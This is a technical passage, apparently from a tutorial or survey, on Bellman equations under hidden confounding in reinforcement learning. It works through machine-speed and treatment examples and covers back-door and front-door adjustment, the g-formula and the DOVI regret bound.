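V(high) = 0.45 + 0.99 [0.8 V(low) + 0.2 V(high)]

The solution gives a value of 53.90 for a low level and 53.79 for a high one. With logged rewards, the equations give 23.90 and 23.79. Every logged reward is too low by 0.3, which lowers every value by 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30 but does not change the ranking of the policies.

Zhang and Bareinboim ran several standard online learning algorithms in this clinic, and none did noticeably better than choosing treatments at random. They call this result somewhat surprising, but the example also explains it. Starting from a low level, random treatment has a value of 52.37, only 3 per cent below the best that any policy based on the level alone can achieve, so the algorithms could improve on it only slightly.

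### When an assumption fails

The equation can give the wrong value when the target policy sees the hidden variable u. Suppose a new operator runs the machine fast on soft material and slowly on hard. The machine then survives each step with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, and the policy's value is 4.26. Someone who knows only that this operator runs fast half the time would enter π(fast) = 0.5 into the equation and get a survival rate of 0.70 and a value of 2.70. Those figures are correct for an operator who chooses the speed by tossing a coin, but this operator's choices depend on the material. Including the material in the state corrects the error. Q* is likewise optimal only among policies that do not see u, which is why its value for the machine, 3.57, is below 4.26.

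The other mechanisms may also respond to the change of policy. If the suppliers learn that the machine now always runs fast and start sending softer material, P(u | s) will differ from what it was under the old operator. The new process may still have a Bellman equation, but with a different T_do. A causal graph of the machine alone would not show this change, because the suppliers react to the policy, not to any single action.

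When the action influences the hidden variable u, the weights in T_do must be P(u | s, do(a)) instead of P(u | s). For example, running a machine fast might heat an unmonitored bearing, and the heat might then break the machine. Here u is the heat, and setting the speed changes its distribution. The Bellman equation still holds if the heat disappears before the next step.

The memoryless condition allows hidden variables at different steps to be correlated, as long as the connection runs through recorded states. For example, hard material could wear down a blade, and operators could choose the next piece according to the blade's recorded condition. But if hard pieces arrive in long batches, the last few steps contain information about the next piece that the recorded state lacks, and the recursion in s alone no longer holds.

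This condition is easy to overlook in published definitions. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues define their "causal MDP" by structural equations for the action, the reward and the next state, but they do not restrict how the hidden variables of different steps are related, so their Bellman equation does not follow from those equations alone. Zhang and Bareinboim's numbered definition in their 2016 paper does not list the condition either, although they describe their hidden variables as "local" and their proof of the Markov property needs it.

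Stationarity is the easiest assumption to give up. Wang and colleagues study episodes of H steps in which the mechanisms may differ from step to step. The value then carries the number of the step:

V_h^π(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) [ r_do,h(s, a) + Σ_s' T_do,h(s' | s, a) V_{h+1}^π(s') ]

The value is zero after the last step, so one can compute all earlier values by working backwards, without discounting or a contraction argument.

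### A hidden cause shared by reward and next state

In the clinic, the hidden variables affected only the rewards, and on the machine, the material affects only survival. When one hidden variable affects both, reward and next state remain correlated even after the agent sets the action. This does no harm to the Bellman equation, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, however strongly the terms are correlated:

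E[r + γ V(s') | s, do(a)] = r_do(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T_do(s' | s, a) V(s')

Suppose the machine earns 2 on soft material and 0 on hard, instead of always 1. At high speed, it is then likely to survive the steps on which it earns 2. The average reward is still 1 and the survival rate is still 0.60, so the value of always running fast is still 2.17, but the risk changes. The standard deviation of the return is 2.45, whereas it would be 1.93 if the reward of 2 or 0 depended on a coin flip unrelated to the material. A risk-sensitive learner therefore needs the joint distribution of reward and next state, not just separate tables of T_do and r_do.

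The agent also cannot exploit the correlation. It can infer from a reward of 2 that the last piece was soft, but the next piece is drawn independently.

### What only estimation needs

The behaviour policy β does not appear in the final equation, and the derivation does not depend on logged data. Two further conditions apply only when a learner computes T_do and r_do from logged data.

One assumption is identification, which means that T_do can be calculated from the recorded data. In the simplest case, which Zhang and Bareinboim call causal consistency in their 2024 report, the interventional probabilities of the next state and reward equal the observational ones. When they differ, other recorded variables may still be enough to calculate T_do.

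The other is overlap. If the operator never ran the machine fast, T_do(working | working, fast) would still be 0.60, and the Bellman equation for the always-fast policy would still be true. But T_obs at high speed would be undefined, because the log would contain no fast steps. This problem would show up as an empty cell in a table of counts. A confounder that makes T_obs differ from T_do wouldn't show up there, because the cell would still contain counts, even though they give the wrong value for T_do.

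A learner does not need either condition for every action, because it can evaluate a policy from T_do and r_do for the actions that the policy takes in the states it can reach.

### Where the equation comes from and what people call it

In their 2016 paper, Zhang and Bareinboim prove the recursions for V and Q as a theorem for deterministic policies. The proof uses structural causal models and three axioms about counterfactuals, and its crucial step is the Markov property. They note that the result matches the standard Bellman equation, but say they know of no earlier proof that allows for unobserved confounders. In 2020, Wang and colleagues define their values under do(π) and call the process a confounded Markov decision process.

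Recent surveys credit other works. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write the equation with P(s', r | s, do(a)) and cite the survey by Deng and colleagues, which is a review and appeared seven years after the theorem. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes the right-hand side as an operator, a rule that turns one table of values into another:

(T_c^π V)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s' P(s' | s, do(a)) [ r(s, a) + γ V(s') ]

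Rawat credits both this "causal Bellman operator" and the definition of the confounded process to Zhang and Bareinboim (2020), *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. That paper is about treatment plans in which each decision may depend on the patient's whole history, in environments it describes as "often non-Markovian", so it is an unlikely source for a recursion over a Markov state. Zhang and Bareinboim's 2016 paper contains both the process and the recursion, and is the better citation.

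Rawat illustrates the Bellman operator with an engine whose hidden grade is good or bad at random in each period. A bad grade raises the engine's chance of degrading from 0.3 to 0.7 and its chance of being kept from 0.25 to 0.75. In the log, the engine degrades after 60 per cent of decisions to keep it, but the interventional probability is 0.5. For a policy that replaces the engine only once it has degraded, the logged probability gives a value of 4.74 instead of the true 5.34. Confounding makes the policy look worse than it is, the opposite of its effect in the fast machine example.

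Rawat also states a lemma, attributed to Kallus and Zhou, that the value computed from logged transitions is wrong whenever T_obs and T_do differ for some state, action and next state. The lemma is too strong as stated, because T_obs and T_do differ for the machine at high speed, yet the value computed from the log for always running slowly is 3.57, which is correct.

The name "causal Bellman equation" has two meanings. Rawat uses it for the equality derived above. In the 2024 report, Zhang and Bareinboim call that equality simply the Bellman equation and use "Causal Bellman Equation" as the title of two theorems that bound the value from below and above. The equality gives a single number but requires T_do and r_do, while the bounds require only the distribution of the logged data and the range of possible rewards. Here, "interventional Bellman equation" means the equality, and "causal Bellman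 bounds" means the bounds in the two theorems.

### Is it only the old equation in clearer notation?

Writing do(a) does not change the recursion itself. The equation has the same form, unique solution and algorithms as before, and the 2016 theorem is not presented as a new recursion. A sceptic could object that the notation adds nothing at all, since the transition function of a Markov decision process was always meant to describe what happens when the agent acts. Bareinboim and colleagues partly agree, arguing that every standard setting in reinforcement learning already encodes a causal model implicitly.

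Unlike the notation alone, the derivation proves that a process with a hidden common cause at every step still has a Bellman equation in the recorded state. This is false for some similar processes, such as the machine with long batches of hard material. The derivation also expresses T_do in terms of the separate mechanisms, which is the starting point for any attempt to calculate T_do from a log.

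The old notation was adequate for most researchers because they could generate as much experience as they liked with policies they chose, so T_obs and T_do were the same. Rawat calls this "simulator omnipotence". Deng and colleagues give the usual definition of the transition function, the probability of the next state "after taking an action", which could mean either T_obs or T_do. For a learner with the operator's log, T(working | working, fast) could therefore be 0.84 or 0.60.

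## What if a hidden cause persists from one step to the next?

So far the machine has received a new piece of material at every step. Suppose it now receives a single piece at the start, soft or hard with equal probability, and works on that piece until the machine breaks. The survival rates are still 0.9 on soft material and 0.3 on hard material at high speed, and 0.8 on either at low speed. The agent sets the speed itself, so its data are free of confounding, but the recursion on the current state still gives wrong values.

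At the first fast step the machine survives with probability 0.60, as before. But survival is evidence about the material. Of the machines that survive one fast step, 0.45/0.60 = 75 per cent have soft material, so the survival rate at the second fast step is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. It keeps rising after that:

| Fast steps survived | Probability that the material is soft | Survival at the next fast step | Value of staying fast |
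|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.29 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 4.87 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 5.12 |

A learner that uses the first-step survival rate of 0.60 in the Bellman equation gets a value of 2.17 for always running fast. The true value is 3.32, the average of 5.26 on soft material and 1.37 on hard. More experiments would not help, because there is no single survival rate to find. If the learner ran many machines fast until they broke and pooled all their steps, it would get a rate of 0.825, because machines with soft material last longer and contribute more steps. That rate gives a value of 3.88, which is too high.

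If the material is new at every step, one can average over it before solving the Bellman equation, but if it lasts, one has to solve the equation for each kind of material and then average the values. Unlike memoryless confounding, this persistent confounding can be detected with a test of the Markov property, because the survival rate depends on how many fast steps the machine has already survived.

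The best action in the state "working" now depends on the past. For a new machine, running slowly is worth 3.57 and running fast is worth 3.32, so slow is better. After the machine survives one fast step, staying fast is worth 4.29, while switching to slow is still worth 3.57. An agent that starts with a new machine should therefore always run it slowly, and it will never find out what the material is. An agent that takes over a used machine needs to know how it has been run.

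### Making the history the state

The most general repair is to treat the whole recorded history h = (s₁, a₁, s₂, …, s_t) as the state. The Markov property then holds trivially, because no recorded past remains outside the state. The recursion becomes

Q*(h, a) = r_do(h, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | h, do(a)) max_a' Q*((h, a, s'), a')

When a hidden cause persists, the agent must have set the earlier actions in h as well as the current one. Suppose h is "working, fast, working". If the agent chose the speed, the material is soft with probability 0.75. If the operator who can see the material chose the speed, the probability is 0.96, because that operator favours high speed on soft material.

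A longer state therefore does not correct for confounding. A learner who conditions on the full history in the operator's log would estimate survival rates of 0.84 at the first fast step and 0.90 at the second, but the agent's own rates are 0.60 and 0.75. The learner would estimate the value of always running fast as 4.97.

Memory can greatly improve a policy even when nothing is hidden. In a two-stage problem from Bareinboim and colleagues, a patient's initial condition is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the treatment succeeds if the second action differs from that condition. A policy based only on the patient's current condition succeeds half the time, while one that uses the initial condition to choose the second action always succeeds.

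Statisticians call a plan of this kind a dynamic treatment regime. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, define it as a sequence of decision rules that follow a patient's changing status. With two stages and one outcome Y at the end, the recursion is

Q₂(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂) = E[Y | s₁, s₂, do(a₁, a₂)]

Q₁(s₁, a₁) = Σ_s₂ P(s₂ | s₁, do(a₁)) max_a₂ Q₂(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂)

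The calculation starts with Q₂ and works backwards. Hidden variables can persist throughout the treatment, because both terms average over everything the record does not determine.

Bareinboim and colleagues solve this recursion for their simulated two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence. The physician starts with behavioural therapy or medication. Two months later, they classify the patient as a responder or a non-responder (s₂) and either continue the treatment or switch to an intensive combination of therapy and medication. The outcome measures abstinence over twelve months on a scale from 0 to 1.

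For a patient with s₁ = 0 who starts with therapy, the best second treatment is worth 0.9846 if s₂ = 0 and 0.7851 if s₂ = 1. These have probabilities 0.475 and 0.525, so Q₁ = 0.880. Medication leads to the same two values but makes the worse one slightly more likely, which gives 0.875. For a patient with s₁ = 1, the gap is much wider, with 0.472 for therapy and 0.100 for medication. Therapy is the better start for everyone, and since half the patients have each initial condition, the best plan has a value of 0.6758. The intensive combination is at least as good as continuing after every possible history, so this plan doesn't need the patient's record, although establishing that required including the record in the calculation.

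### The g-formula

The easiest way to obtain these terms is to run an experiment. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2012) describes the sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial, which randomly assigns patients to treatments at each stage.

Logged data are difficult to analyse when a recorded variable is both an effect of earlier treatment and a cause of later treatment. The epidemiologist James Robins identified this problem in occupational health. In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, Robins (1986) explains that workers who leave a job are no longer exposed to its hazards, but they often leave because they are ill. Standard analyses may then underestimate the harm of exposure whether or not they adjust for leaving. When Robins reanalysed the records of copper smelter workers with a new method, he found that arsenic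 exposure raised both overall and lung cancer mortality, which the standard methods had missed.

*Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 1995) gives a medical example with the same structure. AIDS patients may receive a drug against pneumonia at two times, a₁ and a₂. Physicians check whether a patient has had pneumonia in between (z) before they decide on the second dose. The patient's immune status, which nobody records, affects both pneumonia and survival.

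To illustrate what goes wrong, suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug has no effect on survival. Half the patients have strong immune systems and survive with probability 0.8, and the rest are weak and survive with probability 0.4, so 60 per cent would survive under any plan. A lottery decides who gets the first dose. Without that dose, half of the strong patients and all of the weak ones catch pneumonia, while with it, none of the strong patients and half of the weak ones do. Physicians then give the second dose to 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of the others.

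The drug looks dangerous if we ignore pneumonia, because 47 per cent of patients given both doses survive, against 73 per cent of those given neither. It still looks dangerous when we compare patients with the same pneumonia status. Among those who had pneumonia, 40 per cent survive with the first dose and 53 per cent without it. Among those who did not, 67 per cent survive with the first dose and 80 per cent without it. This happens because pneumonia is a collider between the first dose and immune status, and everyone who gets pneumonia despite the drug has a weak immune system.

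The g-formula combines the same figures correctly:

P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_z P(y | z, a₁, a₂) P(z | a₁)

Each group's survival rate counts in proportion to how common the group is after the first dose. With the first dose this gives 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.60, and without it 0.75 × 0.53 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.60. This is the two-stage recursion with the second action fixed in advance instead of maximised. For n actions, the formula is

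P(y | do(a₁, …, a_n)) = Σ P(y | z₁, …, z_n, a₁, …, a_n) Π_k P(z_k | z₁, …, z_{k−1}, a₁, …, a_{k−1})

where the sum runs over all values of z₁ to z_n.

Pearl and Robins give a graphical condition under which the formula is valid. Each action a_k needs a set z_k of recorded variables, possibly empty, that a_k does not influence. Together with the earlier actions and their sets, z_k must block every path from a_k to the outcome in a modified graph. This graph omits the arrows leaving a_k, so that only non-causal paths remain, and the arrows into later actions, because the plan will set those actions. In the example, the empty set is enough for the first dose, and pneumonia is enough for the second. Immune status can stay hidden and persist throughout because it influenced the physicians only through pneumonia, which they recorded.

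Some choices of z₁ can make it impossible to find a suitable z₂. Pearl and Robins prove that this never happens with minimal sets, from which no variable can be dropped. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a plan that fails it may still be identifiable.

In the original example, the physicians chose the first dose based on earlier bouts of pneumonia, which nobody recorded. The formula still gives the right answer for two doses fixed in advance. But if patients with earlier bouts are also more prone to later ones, P(z | a₁) differs from P(z | do(a₁)). The effect of a plan that chooses the second dose in response to z depends on P(z | do(a₁)), and so does Q₁ in the Bellman equation. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) reduces the problem of identifying the effects of such plans to the ordinary problem of identifying causal effects.

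In *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2003), the statistician Susan Murphy connected this work to the search for the best plan. She writes the backward recursion over histories and calls it "a finite time version of Bellman's equation". Its values can be computed correctly from logged data if there is overlap and there are no unmeasured confounders. Murphy suggests that "no unmeasured direct confounders" would be a better name for the latter condition, since it allows a hidden variable to influence treatment through the recorded history.

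Murphy's motivating example was Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children. Each semester a counsellor scored how well a family was functioning, and a fixed rule used the score to assign the family 16, 8 or 4 home visits for the next semester. If counsellors followed this rule exactly, there could be no hidden confounding. However, the effects of different numbers of visits couldn't be compared directly, because families with the same score all received the same number.

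### Tracking beliefs

The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of steps. After ten steps, a working machine could have followed any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of speeds. If a coin toss chose each speed, a learner would need about a thousand records of machines that lasted that long to see a given sequence once. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, describe the general problem that when the history is used as the state, the mismatch between the logged data and the target policy grows exponentially with the number of steps.

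Most of the history is usually irrelevant. On the machine, all that matters is the probability b that the material is soft. Bayes' rule turns b into b' = 0.9b/(0.3 + 0.6b) after a survived fast step and leaves it alone after a slow one. So the 1,024 sequences lead to only 11 different beliefs, one for each possible number of fast steps. A Bellman equation holds for the belief:

V(b) = max { 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 V(b), 1 + 0.9 (0.3 + 0.6b) V(b') }

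Its solution is V(b) = max {3.57, 1.37 + 3.89b}. The agent should run the machine fast if b is above 0.57 and slowly otherwise.

This approach requires the agent to have a model of something it never sees, including how common soft material is and how each kind of material behaves. For this machine, experiments can supply the model. The fractions of machines that survive one, two and three fast steps are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.378, and these three numbers determine the survival rate of each kind and the proportion of soft material. This works only because the learner knows there are exactly two kinds.

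Computation is also harder. With many hidden states, a belief is a list of probabilities, and no finite table can hold a value for every possible list. Bareinboim and colleagues note that researchers have therefore developed various approximate planning methods for partially observable processes.

Zhang and Jiang study how much data is needed to evaluate a policy when the behaviour policy did not respond to the hidden state. They consider algorithms that use the target policy only on histories in the log, as most standard methods do. No such algorithm can evaluate all history-dependent policies from an amount of data that grows only polynomially with the number of steps and with measures of how well the log covers the hidden states. This holds even if the behaviour policy ignored the past and each observation on its own is informative about the hidden state. Under those conditions, a polynomial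 amount of data is enough for an algorithm that first fits a model of the process by maximum likelihood and then runs the target policy in the model. This algorithm needs a set of candidate models that includes the true one, which is a strong requirement outside of simulations.

### When the log is also confounded

The hardest case is when the hidden cause persists and whoever produced the log responded to it. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares this case with the memoryless one. The paper considers episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, where the hidden variable affects transitions but not rewards, and the target policy does not see it.

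With memoryless confounders, two processes can produce identical logs even though their values under the same target policy differ by almost H, the largest difference possible. If we assume a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the behaviour policy, the gap shrinks but does not disappear, and the smallest error we can guarantee still grows with H.

Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method, can fail when confounders have memory, even if the behaviour policy did not depend on them. The method estimates values by repeatedly regressing the reward plus the next step's estimated value on the current state and action. Kausik and colleagues give an example in which the true value grows in proportion to the horizon H, but the method's estimate grows no faster than the logarithm of H, even with unlimited data. As in the example of the machine with lasting material, the method fails because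 the recorded state omits something that carries over to the next step.

Yet when the hidden variable stays fixed for the whole episode, like an unrecorded genetic condition, its persistence becomes useful. Every step of an episode then carries information about the same hidden value. Kausik and colleagues sort the episodes into groups that behave alike, evaluate the target policy within each group, and average the results by group size:

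V^π(s) = Σ_u P(u) V_u^π(s)

The hidden variable is constant within a group, so it can't confound anything there. With enough data, the estimate converges to the true value, which no method can guarantee for memoryless confounders in general.

The guarantee depends on demanding conditions. The learner must know the number of groups, the mechanisms and policies must stay the same from step to step, and the log must cover what the target policy would do. Any two groups must also respond differently in some situation that both keep returning to, and episodes must be long enough for this difference to show.

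The machine doesn't meet the last two conditions, because it ends up broken on either material, and on hard material a fast machine lasts only 1.4 steps on average. The method could work if someone repaired the machine after each breakdown and put the same piece back. Over 20 fast steps, it would then survive about 18 on soft material and about 6 on hard material.

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Kausik and colleagues note that, for policies that do not use the hidden variable, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They instead offer a gradient method that converges to a policy that small changes cannot improve, though it may not be the best overall. Their policies respond only to the current state, so they don't use what an agent could learn about its own group during an episode.

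Kausik and colleagues tested the approach on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 60-step episodes. They removed each patient's diabetes status from the records, although the policy that generated the data had used it. Their method estimated values much more accurately than fitted Q-evaluation that ignored the confounder. The result depended on the clustering algorithm, and a common alternative with random starting values did worse. They also withheld glucose levels from the clustering step, because these would have made it too easy to tell who had diabetes. A real hospital would have no reason to discard such information, and methods that use proxies for a hidden state depend on it.

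## Which recorded variables let logged data reveal the effect of an action?

Suppose the operator's log now also contains the material for each step, on the machine that receives a new piece every time. In 1,000 working steps, one would expect these counts:

| Material | Fast steps | Survived | Slow steps | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 450 | 405 | 50 | 40 |
| Hard | 50 | 15 | 450 | 360 |

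A learner can now compute the survival rate at high speed separately for soft material (0.9) and hard material (0.3). It then weights the two rates by how common each material is among all steps, not just among fast ones:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

This is the interventional probability, which the learner has obtained without running the machine.

### Back-door adjustment

The calculation is an example of back-door adjustment. A back-door path runs from the action to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the action, such as speed ← material → survival. A set z of recorded variables is sufficient for the adjustment if it meets two conditions:

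- The action does not influence any variable in z.
- Conditioning on s and z blocks every back-door path from the action to the next state and the reward.

To see why, split the interventional probability by the value of z:

T_do(s' | s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s, do(a)) P(s' | s, do(a), z)

By the first condition, setting the action leaves z as it was, so the first factor is P(z | s). By the second, the action and the outcome have no remaining connection except the effect of the action, so the second factor is the logged frequency P(s' | s, a, z). The same argument works for the reward:

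T_do(s' | s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s) P(s' | s, a, z)

r_do(s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s) E[r | s, a, z]

Substituting both into the interventional Bellman equation gives a recursion that contains only logged quantities:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s) { E[r | s, a, z] + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a, z) Σ_a' π(a' | s') Q^π(s', a') }

The agent does not need to see z when it acts. Only the learner needs it, to interpret the log.

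Rawat tested back-door adjustment on the engine with a hidden grade, using twenty simulated logs of 2,000 histories each. Once the log included the grade, the adjustment reduced the average error in the value from 0.60 to 0.01.

Wang and colleagues require only that some recorded part of the confounder meets the conditions, so z need not contain every hidden cause. If the operator judged the material solely by an imperfect hardness gauge, for example, the gauge readings would be enough, because the material could affect the speed only through them.

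Wang and colleagues state the second condition only for the next state, but they also apply the formula to rewards. Their condition is too weak for the clinic with unrecorded mood and wealth, where only the rewards were confounded. An empty z would satisfy the condition there, but the formula would underestimate every reward.

Overlap must now hold for each value of z. If the operator had never run the machine fast on hard material, the log would contain no data for estimating the 0.3. Rare combinations make the estimate less precise. With only 50 fast steps on hard material, the 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.03, nearly all of it from those 50 steps. Adding variables to z tends to produce more combinations with so few steps.

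The ordinary recursion is sometimes valid without extra variables, even though hidden variables influenced the logged actions. Bareinboim and colleagues extend Pearl and Robins's condition for fixed plans to policies that respond to the state. Their condition uses a modified graph in which later actions receive arrows from whatever the target policy observes. At each stage, the earlier actions and the policy's available observations must block every back-door path in this graph from the current action to the reward.

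In a two-stage example, one hidden variable affects the first state and first action, and another affects the second state and second action. The reward depends on the first state, the second action and some noise. Other than through the actions, the hidden variables can affect the reward only through the first state, so conditioning on that state is enough to reveal the actions' effect on the reward. Ordinary dynamic programming on the logged data correctly gives the evaluated policy a value of 0.9.

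### Consequences of the action

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the back-door formula without its conditions on z. Those conditions matter because adjusting for the wrong variable can be worse than not adjusting at all. Suppose the log omits the material but records an alarm that sounds whenever the machine runs fast on hard material. The alarm is partly a consequence of the speed, even though it seems like useful information about the material.

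In the operator's log, the alarm sounds on 5 per cent of all steps. Fast steps have a survival rate of 0.3 with the alarm and 0.9 without it. Adjusting for the alarm therefore gives

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87,

which is further from the true 0.60 than the unadjusted 0.84. The weights are wrong because an agent that always ran fast would hear the alarm on half of all steps.

Adjusting for the alarm biases the estimate even when the operator chooses the speed at random. If the operator tossed a coin, the unadjusted survival rate of 0.60 would be correct. The alarm would sound on a quarter of all steps, and adjusting for it would give 0.75.

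### Front-door adjustment

A consequence of the action can still be useful, but it requires a different formula. Suppose the operator sets the machine's speed with a dial, and a faulty controller makes the machine run at the opposite speed on one step in ten, whatever the material. The log contains the dial setting a and the actual speed m, but not the material.

When the dial is at fast, 90 per cent of pieces are soft, so the machine survives 84 per cent of the steps on which it actually runs fast. When the dial is at slow, only 10 per cent are soft. The controller sometimes runs the machine fast by mistake on these steps, and the machine then survives 36 per cent of the time. The original log lacked this second survival rate, which can be measured here because of the controller's mistakes.

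The two dial settings are equally common, so the average for high speed is again 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.60. At low speed the survival rate is 0.80 for either setting. Turning the dial to fast produces high speed nine times in ten, so its effect is

T_do(working | working, dial at fast) = 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.62.

The raw frequency in the log is 0.836. Using it gives an estimated value of 4.04 for always setting the dial to fast, but the true value is 2.26. Always setting it to slow is better, with a true value of 3.36.

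The general formula for this front-door adjustment is

T_do(s' | s, a) = Σ_m P(m | s, a) Σ_a' P(a' | s) P(s' | s, a', m)

Here a is the action under evaluation, and a' runs over the actions in the log. The formula is valid under three conditions:

- The action affects the next state only through m.
- Given s, no back-door path from a to m is open.
- Given s and a, no back-door path from m to the next state is open.

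The first condition would fail if turning the dial to fast also switched on a cooling fan that protected the machine. The other two would fail if the controller made more mistakes on hard material. The method also requires overlap, meaning that every value of m occurs with every logged action, so it would fail with a perfectly reliable controller. Rawat writes P(m | a) where the formula above has P(m | s, a), which is correct only if the state does not affect m once the action is given.

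In the Bellman equation, the adjustment splits each step into two halves. Wang and colleagues introduce a value for the moment when m is known but the next state is not. With discounting, the recursion is

V_½(s, m) = Σ_s' P(s' | s, do(m)) V(s')

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_m P(m | s, a) V_½(s, m)

The second line needs no correction, because nothing confounds a and m. For the first, the logged action serves as the back-door variable:

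P(s' | s, do(m)) = Σ_a' P(a' | s) P(s' | s, a', m)

Wang and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If m or the hidden variable also affects the reward, the three conditions must hold for the reward as well, and its average needs the same adjustment.

### Coupons on a ride-hailing platform

Suitable intermediate variables are uncommon because the hidden variable has to influence the action and the outcome but not the step between them. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plausible case from a large ride-hailing company. When a customer enters a destination, the company uses an algorithm to decide whether to offer a coupon for 20 per cent off, but staff intervene during storms, concerts and sports events, when there are too few drivers. These events also affect whether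 customers order a ride, and the data do not include them.

The intermediate variable is the final discount on the ride, which can differ from the coupon because other promotions may apply. Customers see the final discount but not which promotion produced it, so the coupon plausibly affects their behaviour only through the discount. The remaining two conditions require the other promotions to be unrelated to the unrecorded events. Shi and colleagues assume this, but a company that also cut its other promotions during storms would violate both conditions.

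Their Bellman equation keeps the logged action and the intermediate variable as arguments of Q:

Q^π(s, a, m) = E[r + γ V^π(s') | s, a, m]

V^π(s) = Σ_a* π(a* | s) Σ_m P(m | s, a*) Σ_a P(a | s) Q^π(s, a, m)

The target policy chooses the action a*, which determines how likely each discount is. The logged action a is included because it contains information about the hidden events, and averaging over it removes their influence. As in the rest of this section, the hidden variables must be memoryless.

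Shi and colleagues estimate Q by repeated regression and combine the result with an estimate that reweights the logged rewards. The combined estimate converges to the true value if the model of the intermediate variable is correct and either the models of Q and of the logged actions are correct or the weights for how often the target policy visits each state are correct. In simulations, it had a smaller bias than three standard methods that assume no hidden confounding. Adding the intermediate variable to the state did not correct the standard methods' bias.

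Shi and colleagues compared two policies using real data from one week of ride requests in one city. One policy gives each customer a coupon with probability 0.5. The other, a targeted policy, gives coupons to 70 per cent of customers in areas with far more free drivers than requests, and to 30 per cent elsewhere. Using the front-door method, they estimated that the targeted policy was better by 0.63 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 1.23). Using a standard method, they estimated that it was worse by 0.96 (interval −2.07 to 0.14).

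The positive estimate makes sense because the targeted policy sends discounts where drivers are idle. But Shi and colleagues did not run the two policies in an experiment, so the true difference is unknown. The lower limit of 0.03 is barely above zero, and the two intervals overlap slightly. The standard method's interval includes zero, so it does not support Shi and colleagues' remark that this method finds the random policy "much better". The example shows that the choice of adjustment can reverse the sign of an estimate in real data, but it is weak evidence that the front-door estimate is right.

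### Combining a log with online learning

Adjustment can also give an online learner a head start. Wang and colleagues developed deconfounded optimistic value iteration (DOVI) for this purpose. The agent starts with a log of n episodes in which z is recorded, then acts for K episodes of H steps each without seeing the confounder.

DOVI assumes a linear structure. A known function φ turns each combination of s, a and z into a list of d numbers, its features. The transition probabilities and average rewards are weighted sums of these features, with unknown weights:

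P(s' | s, a, z) = φ(s, a, z) · μ(s')

E[r | s, a, z] = φ(s, a, z) · θ

All of these may differ from step to step. For the machine, φ could have one entry for each combination of speed and material, equal to 1 for the current combination and 0 for the others.

**Adjusting the features.** DOVI averages the features over z in the same way as back-door adjustment averages the probabilities:

ψ(s, a) = Σ_z P(z | s) φ(s, a, z)

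Therefore, T_do(s' | s, a) = ψ(s, a) · μ(s'). For the machine at high speed, the entries of ψ for fast on soft material and fast on hard material are each ½.

**Pooling the data.** The same weights μ and θ apply to both kinds of data, so one regression can use both. Starting from the last step and working backwards, DOVI chooses the weights ω that minimise

Σ_online [r + V(s') − ω · ψ(s, a)]² + Σ_log [r + V(s') − ω · φ(s, a, z)]² + λ|ω|²

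where V is the current estimate for the next step and the last term keeps the weights small. A logged step enters with the features of the material actually used, and an online step enters with the average. Using ψ for both would bring the confounding back, because the material on the operator's fast steps was soft 90 per cent of the time, not 50.

**Adding a bonus.** The estimate of Q is ω · ψ(s, a) plus a bonus for uncertainty, up to a cap. The bonus is

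β √(log det(Λ + ψψᵀ) − log det Λ)

where β is a constant and det is the determinant. The matrix Λ is the sum of the products φφᵀ over the log and ψψᵀ over the online data, plus λ times the identity matrix. It measures how much information the data contain about each feature. The agent takes the action with the highest total in each state, adds the new episode to the data and repeats the procedure. This is the "optimistic" part: an action looks attractive if it is good or if the agent knows little about it.

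With λ = 1, the 500 fast steps in the table at the start of this section would reduce the initial bonus for high speed to 12 per cent of its value without a log. About nine-tenths of the remaining uncertainty would come from having so few fast steps on hard material. If the operator had never run fast on hard material, at least 74 per cent of the bonus would remain however long the log was, and the agent would have to explore high speed itself.

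### The regret bound

Regret is the total value the agent loses over its K online episodes compared with the best policy that does not see the confounder. With T = HK steps in total, Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, DOVI's regret is at most of order

Δ_H √(d³H³T)

The square root is the usual bound for learning online without a log. The factor Δ_H measures how much the online data add to what the log already contains:

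Δ_H = (1/√(dH²)) Σ_h √(log det Λ_h^end − log det Λ_h^start)

Here Λ_h^start is the matrix for step h computed from the log alone, and Λ_h^end also includes all K online episodes. If the log is empty or uninformative, Δ_H is only a logarithmic factor and the bound is the usual one. Δ_H shrinks when the log is large and covers all the features that matter online.

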